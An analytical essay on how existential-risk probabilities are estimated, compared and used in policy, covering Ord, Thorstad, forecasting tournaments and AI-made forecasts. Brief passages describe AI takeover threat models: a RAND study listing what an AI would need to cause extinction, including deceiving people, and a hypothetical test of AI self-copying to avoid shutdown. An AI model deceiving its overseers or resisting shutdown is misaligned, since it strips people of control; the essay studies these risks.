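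These values can affect the numbers through the definition of the outcome. Under Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Someone happy with that future could accept all of Bostrom's forecasts and still arrive at a lower risk. Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, seems more neutral, but he leaves the question of what that potential is to a "Long Reflection" after humanity has reached safety. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to something not yet defined.

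Cremer and Kemp concede that an unusual moral view may still be correct, and that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter. Their objection to relying on such a view therefore matters much less for the 2008 survey and the bounds on natural risk, which concern extinction, than for Ord's one in six. His table doesn't separate extinction from other catastrophes, so readers can't work out how much of the total depends on his idea of a good future. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying extinction risk separately from the ethics of what future to aim for. That would help even people who share Ord's values see which part of an estimate a critic is disputing.

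Cremer and Kemp also want more democratic ways of deciding which risks are worth taking. That is reasonable for choices about values, but it might not produce better probabilities. When researchers asked members of the public about extinction, the answers changed nearly a million-fold with the format of the question. Consulting a wider range of experts is more promising, but Manheim's specialists refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations. The most knowledgeable people outside the field may therefore be the least willing to take part.

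### Lists of hazards and chains of failures

Cremer and Kemp also object that the field lists hazards and considers whether each could kill everyone. Researchers who study ordinary disasters also look at how exposed people are, how vulnerable their societies are, and whether the response makes things worse. A moderate volcanic eruption might do enormous damage if it hit infrastructure the world depends on. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be fairly safe in itself, but if a war or a solar storm stopped the spraying for long enough, the suppressed warming would arrive all at once.

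Cremer and Kemp think that looking for a single fatal hazard also favours speculative hazards. Scientists know enough about climate change to limit what anyone can plausibly claim about it, while nobody can yet rule out every story about AI. They warn that a field that keeps looking for "the one hazard to kill them all" will end up writing science fiction.

Ord meant the figures in his table to include the indirect effects of great-power war and climate change. But he was sceptical of stories in which two independent disasters coincide, whereas Cremer and Kemp argue that disasters often aren't independent.

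Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe eruption this century and a 10% chance that world trade breaks down. Neither alone could end civilisation, but together they would have a 20% chance of doing so. If the two are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. If an eruption raises the chance of a breakdown to 50%, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. Someone who assessed each hazard in isolation would put both risks at zero.

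Bayesian networks can represent links like these, but when Beard and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had used one to study existential risk directly. One reason may be that they require so many judgments. A network of ten possible failures, each of which could affect all the later ones, needs 1,023 probabilities. Most of them would be guesses, so Cremer and Kemp's approach could describe the world more realistically and still give a less reliable total. It may be most useful for finding weaknesses that people can fix, which doesn't require a total.

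### How a high risk shortens the future

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high risk of extinction can make reducing that risk less valuable to anyone who cares mainly about the distant future. People usually assume the reverse. He accepts high estimates, such as Ord's one in six, for the sake of argument and disputes what people conclude from them.

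Thorstad starts with a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk of extinction stays at one in six per century, extinction arrives on average in the sixth century, after five complete ones, so the future is worth 5*v*, where *v* is the value of one complete century. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999*v*.

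If people halve the risk for this century only, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12, they raise the chance of surviving the century by 1 in 12. Surviving is worth 6*v*, for this century and the five expected to follow, so the gain is 0.5*v*. If the risk is instead 1 in 600 per century, halving it for this century raises the chance of survival by only 1 in 1,200, but survival is worth 600*v*, so the gain is again 0.5*v*. Halving a higher risk raises the chance of survival more, but a higher risk also shortens the expected future, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

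High risk weakens the case for reducing it even more if people can remove only a fixed amount. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%. Assuming that later centuries will be better doesn't help the pessimist much either. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth almost 50,000*v* at a risk of 0.2%, but only 4.5*v* at a risk of 20%.

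Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied the same reasoning to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme against pandemics. They counted about 10¹⁶ life-years lost in an extinction, which assumes that nothing else would have killed humanity for a million years or more. With a constant total risk of 20% a century, the expected loss is about 5 × 10¹². If the risk from engineered pandemics is the 2% given in the 2008 survey, and the programme lowers risk only in the century it covers, the cost rises from 12.5 cents per life-year to $250, compared with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

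The 2% and the roughly 20% come from the same survey. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used its estimate for pandemics but did not account for its estimate of the other risks.

### The time of perils

The best answer to Thorstad is that risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a species can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If it survives this period, it reaches safety. Ord holds a similar view, and his numbers depend on it. According to Aird, he gives humanity about a 50% chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and achieving something close to its best possible future. He also gives it a five in six chance of surviving the next hundred years, which implies that its chance of success if it survives them is about 60%. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving twenty centuries would be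 only 2.6%.

Thorstad agrees that a time of perils could restore the enormous value of reducing risk, but only if it is short and very little risk remains afterwards. His table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, starting from 20% a century:

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
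| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Pessimists have to explain why the risk would fall from 20% to a small fraction of 1% within a few centuries. They think it is high now because of powerful new technology, and future technology will presumably be even more powerful. Thorstad examines three explanations.

One reason given for expecting existential risk to fall is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, so he tests it with the example of greater unity between countries. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. It might then take the risk twenty times as seriously, but he thinks that would still be far too little to lower the risk enough.

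Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model offers another explanation. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible society spends a growing share of its wealth on safety. Under some assumptions, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for a time of perils. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists mainly fear AI and engineered diseases, which come from advancing technology. The result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety. In practice, each country would prefer others to pay, and pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little.

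Space settlement is the third. A colony on Mars would protect humanity against an asteroid, but asteroids and other natural risks make up very little of Ord's total. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" could hold out against an AI able to take over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but humanity probably won't have them for thousands of years.

These doubts are convincing against anyone who is sure that safety is coming, but reducing risk can be very valuable without that certainty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the perils last two centuries and the risk per century then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if safety is impossible. To keep the value low, Thorstad would have to show that early and lasting safety is very unlikely,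 and his criticisms of three explanations don't show that. He also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks, because a proper discussion would not fit in his paper. That may be the most important route to safety for people who expect AI to surpass humans this century.

Thorstad shows that the one-in-six estimate can't support the usual conclusion without a second forecast, of the risk in later centuries, and the evidence for that forecast is even weaker. His argument largely doesn't affect the case for protecting people alive today, because their lives are no less valuable if a later century turns out to be dangerous.

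### Routes to extinction without a probability

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published a study that avoided using probabilities. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined three ways AI might kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered diseases, and deliberate overheating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. For each, they considered what would physically have to happen and whether people could prevent it.

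RAND researchers found that human extinction would be very hard to bring about. Even a war that used every existing nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, so an AI would also have to find a way to kill them. But the researchers could not rule out extinction by disease or by greenhouse gases. They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it or failed to notice.

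The study's list of four abilities is useful in a way that Ord's 1 in 10 is not, because developers and governments can watch for each ability and try to prevent it without agreeing on a number. If AI began to run its own power stations and repair its own data centres, for example, one of the obstacles would be disappearing. The study also gives critics specific claims about warheads, germs and gases to check.

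Without probabilities, however, "cannot rule out" applies equally to a risk of one in five and one in a billion. Ord wanted to avoid this ambiguity, and it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on AI compared with pandemics. The study is also narrower than Ord's estimate because it covers only extinction, while an AI that permanently took control of the world and left people alive would still be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp's criticism of hazard lists applies here too, since examining one route at a time can miss a combination of smaller disasters.

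## How forecasting tournaments compare

Beard and colleagues rated structured elicitation, in which experts discuss their estimates and then revise them, above an ordinary survey. A forecasting tournament adds prizes for good forecasts. In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament that covered the main risks FHI had studied. Most gave much lower odds of human extinction than participants at the 2008 conference had.

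### Paying for forecasts about 2100

The conference participants filled in a form once, with no reward for careful answers. In a tournament, people compete for money, write down their reasons and argue with teammates before they settle on a number. Some of them may be superforecasters, whose forecasting record covers events up to about two years ahead.

It is difficult to reward forecasters for accuracy on questions that won't be resolved until 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for such tournaments that FHI published as a technical report, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organisers divide proven forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer, so everyone can be scored within days. If one team is carefully estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic, the other can best predict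 its answer by estimating that chance carefully too, which gives even forecasters who only want the prize a reason to seek the truth.

This works only if people expect each other to be careful. If each team expects the other to answer 1% without thinking, 1% scores best whatever the evidence. Karger and colleagues wanted rules that would discourage collusion and lazy guessing. They called the method a silver standard, which deserves trust only where it also improves forecasts that can be checked. But no rule can remove a mistake that everyone shares. If one forecaster knew that a risk was 10% and everyone else was about to predict 1%, that forecaster would score best by predicting 1% too.

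### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters, 89 experts and 59 questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts for another debate, and everyone could revise their answers. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the organisers, adds that the organisers gave prizes for good written reasons and used reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030.

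The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as any fall in the world's population below 5,000. The table compares the tournament medians with the earlier estimates. The tournament totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Who | Outcome | Period | From AI | From any cause |
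|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference | Human extinction | By 2100 | 5% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% | 16.7% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 12% | 20% |
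| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2.1% | 9% |

The experts' figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists.

Part of the gap between Ord's estimates and the superforecasters' comes from definitions, since the tournament's figures leave out an AI takeover that kills few people. But the superforecasters were also more optimistic about disasters that do kill people. Even if every event that killed a tenth of humanity also destroyed its future, their total would be only 9%.

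The gap between Ord's estimates and the superforecasters' depends on the danger. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, close to Ord's 0.1% for existential catastrophe. Ord's figure for AI is 26 times theirs, and his figure for engineered pandemics is about 330 times their 0.01%. The forecasters didn't debate engineered pandemics during the tournament because the funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens might spread dangerous information. The organisers asked about them only in a single survey afterwards.

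Compared with the 2008 participants, the superforecasters also thought a disaster was much less likely to go on to kill everyone. Dividing each median for extinction by the median for a catastrophe, as before, gives a rough comparison.

| Cause | 2008 conference | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 2% |
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 1% |

For the tournament's AI experts, the ratio for AI was 25%. The forecasters' written reasons help explain these lower figures. Several teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, and that an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions of people in remote places. Others argued that an AI might improve itself until it found a way, and that it might need to succeed only once.

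The experts were not representative of their professions. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to figures in the full report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, although knowledge of AI is of little use in estimating those risks. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from general optimism or pessimism.

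### Why months of argument changed so few minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. This was partly for practical reasons. One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. The same participant described teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another thought comment threads were a poor place to settle such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls.

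Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also suggest a psychological reason. Methodically weighing the evidence should have brought participants closer together over four months, but they may instead have looked for support for what they already believed, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was, which supports this explanation.

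The long-run pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who sincerely expected AI to stay fairly harmless for decades and then become very dangerous would make the same forecasts. Superforecasters were equally safe from embarrassment when they gave low estimates for 2100.

Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the optimists. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other's views.

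In April and May 2023, some of the same researchers tried again with fewer people and a single subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants read, forecast and argued for eight weeks, partly on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

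The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a lasting dystopia. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the political and public attention that AI began to receive after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics had told them. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. But the researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so these participants may have been harder to persuade than most.

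The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers that would change somebody's mind. In this invented example, testers will report by 2030 on whether an AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down:

| Forecaster | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 60% | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |

The two forecasters are now 24 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to 32 points after a "yes" and shrink to 9.5 after a "no". An observer who puts the chance of "yes" at 40% should expect a gap of (0.4 × 32) + (0.6 × 9.5), or 18.5 points. If the observer and both forecasters agreed on the chance of "yes", the expected gap would stay at 24. So a test will bring two forecasters closer on average only if they expect different results from it.

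The real cruxes would narrow disagreement far less. One of the best, which closely resembled the invented one, was whether METR or a similar organisation would find such abilities by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions, and collected 75.

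Both sides expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

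These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly beside a more intelligent species. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

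The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Their estimates for a shorter period had differed more than a hundredfold. The longer period explains only part of the change, because the question also counted a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being, which people could survive and perhaps reverse.

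### Checking the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's questions. The clearest failure in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is on AI, where both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
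| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster change in both fields, so they were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI and more wrong about climate technology.

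Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but it still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

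Accuracy on these near-term questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of long-term risks such as extinction. The superforecasters' record is therefore a weak reason to prefer their 1% estimate to the experts' 6%, and their poor forecasts on AI are a weak reason to dismiss that estimate.

AI has progressed faster than the superforecasters predicted, which may seem a reason to raise their figure for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following period, with superforecasters underestimating progress most and AI experts less. A survey after the tournament shows roughly how much difference faster progress would make. When 78 superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' rose from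 2% to 6%. Even when they assumed AGI, the superforecasters gave a lower estimate than the experts did without that assumption. As with the estimates by Fodor, Carlsmith and Ord, most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do once it existed.

The next large set of questions is due to resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

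### Asking the machines

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts made entirely by AI and rerun every week. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short explanation. At launch, the headline figure was the median of four models' answers. The table, based on the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), compares the models with a panel of human experts who answered similar questions in May and June 2026. A catastrophe again means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

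| By the end of | From AI: models | From AI: experts | Any cause: models | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the models' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, perhaps from a later weekly run. At the launch, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high on the assumption that AI would improve faster than forecast over the next six months.

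For 2100, the models' 12.3% and 19% almost match the tournament experts' 12% and 20%. The models may have reached those numbers by their own reasoning, or they may have anchored on published figures, which is an obvious risk for systems trained on human writing. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models, at their default settings, gave a median of 10.0%, which is exactly Ord's figure. The newer models' estimates were closer together than the older models', but the models learned from much the same text, so their estimates are not independent.

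The human panel's figures for 2100 are about half those of the tournament's experts, although AI had advanced much faster than either group in the tournament expected. The panels contained different people, so the gap shows how much an "expert estimate" depends on which experts are asked, not that experts have become less worried.

The best reason to take AI forecasters seriously is their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, they probably reached parity with superforecasters on a standard test. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that parity here means the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks researchers now need to learn how quickly that skill fades on less ordinary questions. Researchers have not settled this for people either. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*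 cites a literature review that found no good data on whether skilled short-range forecasters can also make good long-range forecasts.

### What scoring can test

Forecasters usually earn their reputation by predicting a precise outcome by a deadline and waiting to see if they were right. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the outcome is the death of all humans. Nobody could collect on a correct forecast, as with Bostrom's bet on extinction, and this also distorts forecasters' incentives.

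A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a forecaster who believes that the chance of an event is 10% and writes down *p*, the expected score is:

0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × *p*²

If a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening and reports a probability of *p*, their expected penalty under a squared-error scoring rule is 0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × *p*². This is lowest when *p* is 10%, so the forecaster does best by reporting their true belief. But if the event is extinction, nobody will be left to apply the first term. The remaining term, 0.9 × *p*², is lowest when *p* is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would always predict survival.

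Forecasts of smaller disasters can be scored even if the disasters happen, because people would survive to do it. The AI dashboard includes forecasts of epidemics, cyberattacks and other harms at several levels of severity, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. People may not have to wait long for some results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both experts and superforecasters consider a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050.

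Comparing forecasters on rare events requires forecasts of many possible events. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%, so if none happens, the result will hardly favour either group. But if one forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent disasters, another gives 5%, and none happens, that result is about 60 times as likely under the lower forecasts. Real disasters would provide less evidence because they often share causes, such as a war that could bring about a dozen of them.

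A good record on smaller disasters would not test a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. The superforecasters and the 2008 conference differ by a factor of 2.3 in their median estimates for an AI disaster that kills about a billion people, but by a factor of 5.6 in the implied chance that such a disaster goes on to kill everyone. The superforecasters and the AI experts of 2022 nearly agree on the chance that the disaster goes on to kill everyone, at 18% and 25%, but differ by a factor of 5.6 on the chance of the disaster itself. Decades of scores on smaller AI disasters could therefore do much more to settle the 2022 dispute than to show whether the conference was right.

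## How the numbers entered policy and public debate

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of a forecast for 2100, but politicians, journalists and campaigners already use such forecasts. A minister might quote a probability in a speech, take up the idea of existential risk without any number, or change a budget because the probability is high. Only the last of these would show that the probability had affected policy, and it is the hardest to document because governments rarely record how much weight they gave to one figure.

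### A report written for decision-makers

In February 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works for stronger global governance, published probabilities for most of the dangers that FHI studied. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) wrote *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* to reach "key decision-makers", especially in finance and security policy. They suspected that these risks got so little attention partly because nobody had put numbers on them. Armstrong, from FHI, wrote the chapter describing the risks. Dennis Pamlin, who managed the project for the foundation, wrote the rest, including the chapter of probabilities.

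Pamlin and Armstrong gave most risks two probabilities, one for an infinite impact and one for reaching the infinite threshold. An infinite impact, in their terms, is the end of all human life, or a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation never recovers. The infinite threshold is a lower level of damage, bad enough to start a chain of events that could lead to an infinite impact. The last column below divides the second probability by the first.

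| Risk | Reaches the threshold | Infinite impact | Impact ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1.3% |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1.5% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
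| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | 100% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |

All the figures cover 100 years except those for climate change, which cover 200. Over the same period, their climate figure is therefore about a twentieth of Ord's 1 in 1,000, rather than the tenth that the printed percentages suggest. They gave only a threshold figure, 0.5%, for ecological catastrophe, and found no estimates for a collapse of the global economic and political system or for bad global governance.

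Pamlin and Armstrong reasoned that an AI able to do damage on the scale of the threshold could probably go on to cause an infinite impact, so they gave the same range, 0 to 10%, for both. The infinite-impact figures for the other eight risks add up to about 0.14%, so the total is about 1 in 740 if the risk from AI is zero and about 1 in 10 if it is 10%. A government using these figures to judge the overall risk would have learned mainly that it depended on AI, which Pamlin and Armstrong said was the risk people knew least about.

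They took most of these numbers from existing estimates, which ranged from rigorous calculations for asteroids to "guesstimates by interested experts" for AI, and called the results placeholders. Their notes cite FHI's 2008 conference survey and a 2013 blog post, including its readers' comments, as the sources for the AI range. The 2015 figure for AI therefore partly repeats the survey's and is not fully independent of it.

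Other figures are harder to trace. For synthetic biology, the notes cite the 2008 survey among several sources, but the 0.01% estimate is 1/200 of the survey's median for extinction by an engineered pandemic. The survey is the only source cited for unknown risks, but it published no median for them. No sources are listed for supervolcanoes, the risk on which Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate is furthest from Ord's.

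They were more careful than Ord in one respect, because they rated each risk on how well people understand the path to disaster, how much data exists, and whether the available numbers are calculations or guesses. These ratings resemble the separate statements of confidence that climate scientists use, which Ord's table lacks.

Pamlin and Armstrong also hoped to interest actuaries, who work out how much money insurers need in reserve. A common rule says that an insurer should have a 199 in 200 chance of surviving the coming year. If all the threshold figures above are combined with the figure for ecological catastrophe, with AI at its maximum of 10% and the risks treated as independent, the chance of at least one such event is about 27% in a century, or about 1 in 325 in an average year. This is below the 1 in 200 chance of failure that the rule allows, so an insurer following it could ignore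 all of these risks together. Pamlin and Armstrong warned that a one-year horizon might make things worse, because some investments reduce this year's risks by adding to later ones.

They wrote that the report's success would depend on concrete results and suggested several, including early warning systems and a Global Risk Organisation. Publishing numbers for decision-makers was only a first step, and it does not show that any decision-maker used them.

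### *The Precipice* and the United Nations

Ord's book reached governments more visibly. In his February 2024 talk, Ord said that one British prime minister had quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the UN (Boris Johnson, in 2021), another had held a summit on existential risk from AI, and the UN had begun to treat existential risks as a major priority. Cremer and Kemp, who are much more critical of the field, also report that its ideas have entered the Secretary-General's reports on the UN's future direction.

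In these cases, people adopted an idea. Ord did not mention any government adopting his estimate of one in six, or his one in ten for AI. A speaker can quote a comparison or phrase from a book without using its probabilities.

Ord lists several decisions that governments made about AI in this period. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China. A year later President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of the most capable AI systems, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the British summit, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

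Ord explains these decisions without referring to a probability. The export controls were meant to keep the best chips out of China and delay its chip industry. Public concern rose after people had used ChatGPT and its successors. Then, in May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, said they were deeply worried about what they had helped create. Ord's figures may have earlier persuaded some of the people who went on to persuade governments. Showing that would require evidence such as a statement from a minister or official that the figures had mattered, and Ord doesn't cite any.

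Public statements about AI were already using different terms for the risk. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and many others signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, followed with a statement that called AI an existential threat. Neither group needed to settle which outcome it meant, since neither gave a number. The difference between extinction and a broader existential threat matters more when someone assigns a percentage to the risk.

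### An Australian minister's one in six

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, gave a lecture on human extinction at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026. In the text, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he defines extinction as "the complete loss of our species", with no survivors and no recovery. He then says that Toby Ord puts the odds of "such a catastrophe" at one in six over the coming century.

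Ord's one in six covers unrecoverable collapse and lasting dystopia as well as extinction. Later in the lecture, Leigh correctly calls the same 17% the chance of an existential catastrophe. A few lines on, he gives the number a third meaning when he says that AI and engineered pandemics make up about three quarters of "all catastrophic risk", a phrase that would normally include disasters from which humanity recovers.

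The substitution affects Leigh's own economics. He measures the value of the future with a standard formula:

*W* = E ∫ e^(−ρt) *u*(*c*ₜ) *S*ₜ d*t*

*u* is the well-being people get from their consumption *c* at time *t*, and ρ is the discount rate. *S* is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. E means an average over possible futures. Under a permanent world dictatorship, *S* would stay at 1 because people would still be alive and consuming something, however miserable they were. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Ord's risk is extinction. The chance that *S* drops to 0 this century is then 1 in 12, and the other 1 in 12 enters the formula as a lasting, very low value of *u*.

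Leigh allows that a catastrophe might count as extinction for his purposes if it permanently ruled out recovery, which is reasonable for an argument about losing the future. But anyone in the audience who concluded that Ord gives a one in six chance of everybody dying would be wrong. Ord has not published a separate estimate for extinction. Leigh thanks Ord for comments on earlier drafts, but it isn't clear whether Ord saw that sentence.

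Leigh adds that surveys of experts "have come up with similar figures". His source, Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), includes only one survey of experts, the 2008 conference survey, which gave a figure of 19% and had 13 participants by Beard and colleagues' count. Newberry, Ord and the two people who ran the survey all worked at FHI. The other figures in the same passage are individual estimates by Leslie, Bostrom and Ord, and a median of 1% from more than 700 forecasts on Metaculus. The 1% is the only figure from a large group, and it is about a seventeenth of Ord's.

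The claim that experts agree with Ord depends on a small, informal poll by his own colleagues about a different outcome. By 2026 there was better evidence from the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

Newberry had blurred the terms before Leigh did. Newberry introduces the individual estimates as figures for existential catastrophe, although Leslie's was for extinction. Newberry then summarizes them as "broad agreement" that the risk of human extinction in the next hundred years is probably between 1% and 20%, a twentyfold range.

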